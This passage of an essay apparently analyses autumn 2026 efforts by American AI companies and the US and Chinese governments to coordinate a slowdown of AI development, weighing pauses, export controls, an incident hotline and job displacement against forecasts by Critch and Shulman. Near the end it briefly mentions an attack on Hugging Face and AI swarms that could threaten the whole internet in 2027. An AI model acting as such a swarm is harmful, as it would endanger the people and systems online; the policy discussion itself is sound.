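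Johnson and Lifland both start from the competition between the United States and China, but Johnson concludes that the United States cannot risk slowing down, while Lifland concludes that it needs an agreement. Lifland would pause research on improving AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume the research only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

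A pause could be more convincing than a speech, because a government that was bluffing would be less willing to give up part of its lead. But a pause also reduces a government's leverage. If a six-month pause cut its lead from nine months to three and the talks then failed, the United States would be in a weaker position than when it started.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to talk to China about safety while keeping export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills in Congress as ways to restrain China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls have helped them keep a large advantage in computing power.

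Export controls could help the United States bargain for a slowdown, but only if it is willing to relax them. China might also suspect that a slowdown was meant to keep it permanently behind. Even if both countries wanted to limit computing power, the United States would presumably argue for equal percentage cuts and China for a common ceiling.

By November the United States and China had made only modest progress. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, the danger in Critch's military example, but it does not require either country to slow down.

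### People who had no part in the talks

Amodei's three steps and five principles do not determine how people and companies will share the wealth that AI creates. A successful slowdown could therefore postpone replacement without making it less likely. If AI took over most paid work in twelve years instead of ten, people would have two more years to secure an income or pass new laws, but the slowdown itself would not guarantee either.

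The people whose jobs are at risk had no representative in the companies' discussions. The four subscribers in Buist v. Anthropic are suing as customers, and their interest in better products may conflict with other people's interest in keeping their jobs. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time for public debate. Legislation would also give voters some influence. But Amodei presents coordinated pacing partly as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

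The events of autumn 2026 also tested only bargaining between people. AI systems did not negotiate for the companies, and nobody tried the more advanced tools that Critch and Krueger proposed.

### Critch's forecast and Shulman's

Critch's description of the companies' situation fits these events well. Senior employees said that competition kept them from slowing down alone, several chief executives agreed that the industry should slow down, and antitrust law was an obstacle. But he expected research on bargaining to be what was missing, and the main obstacles so far have been legal and political. Better methods might have helped with verification, but they would not have changed Hawley's vote.

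This may also not have been a bargaining failure in the strict sense, because Zuckerberg and Trump apparently did not want a slowdown at all. If they thought the danger was exaggerated, stronger evidence might change their minds, and embedded evaluators who publish their findings could provide some. If they understood the danger and wanted to race anyway, the others would need a law or some other leverage over them.

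The attack on Hugging Face was a sudden and clear warning. If companies could not agree on a speed limit after that, they will probably find it even harder to agree about the slow change that Critch fears most, especially if their customers like the change.

Shulman was right that a small number of people could do the bargaining, since the leaders of the main American companies fitted around one table in the White House. He also expected governments to treat a threat of extinction more like nuclear war than like climate change, which the American government has not yet done. But he was predicting how leaders would act with honest and very capable AI advisers, which did not exist in 2026. He had expected the more important coordination problems to arise before such advisers existed. If Amodei is right about how quickly AI swarms are improving, a swarm could threaten the whole internet between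 March and September 2027, and governments would then have much less reason to call the warnings exaggerated.
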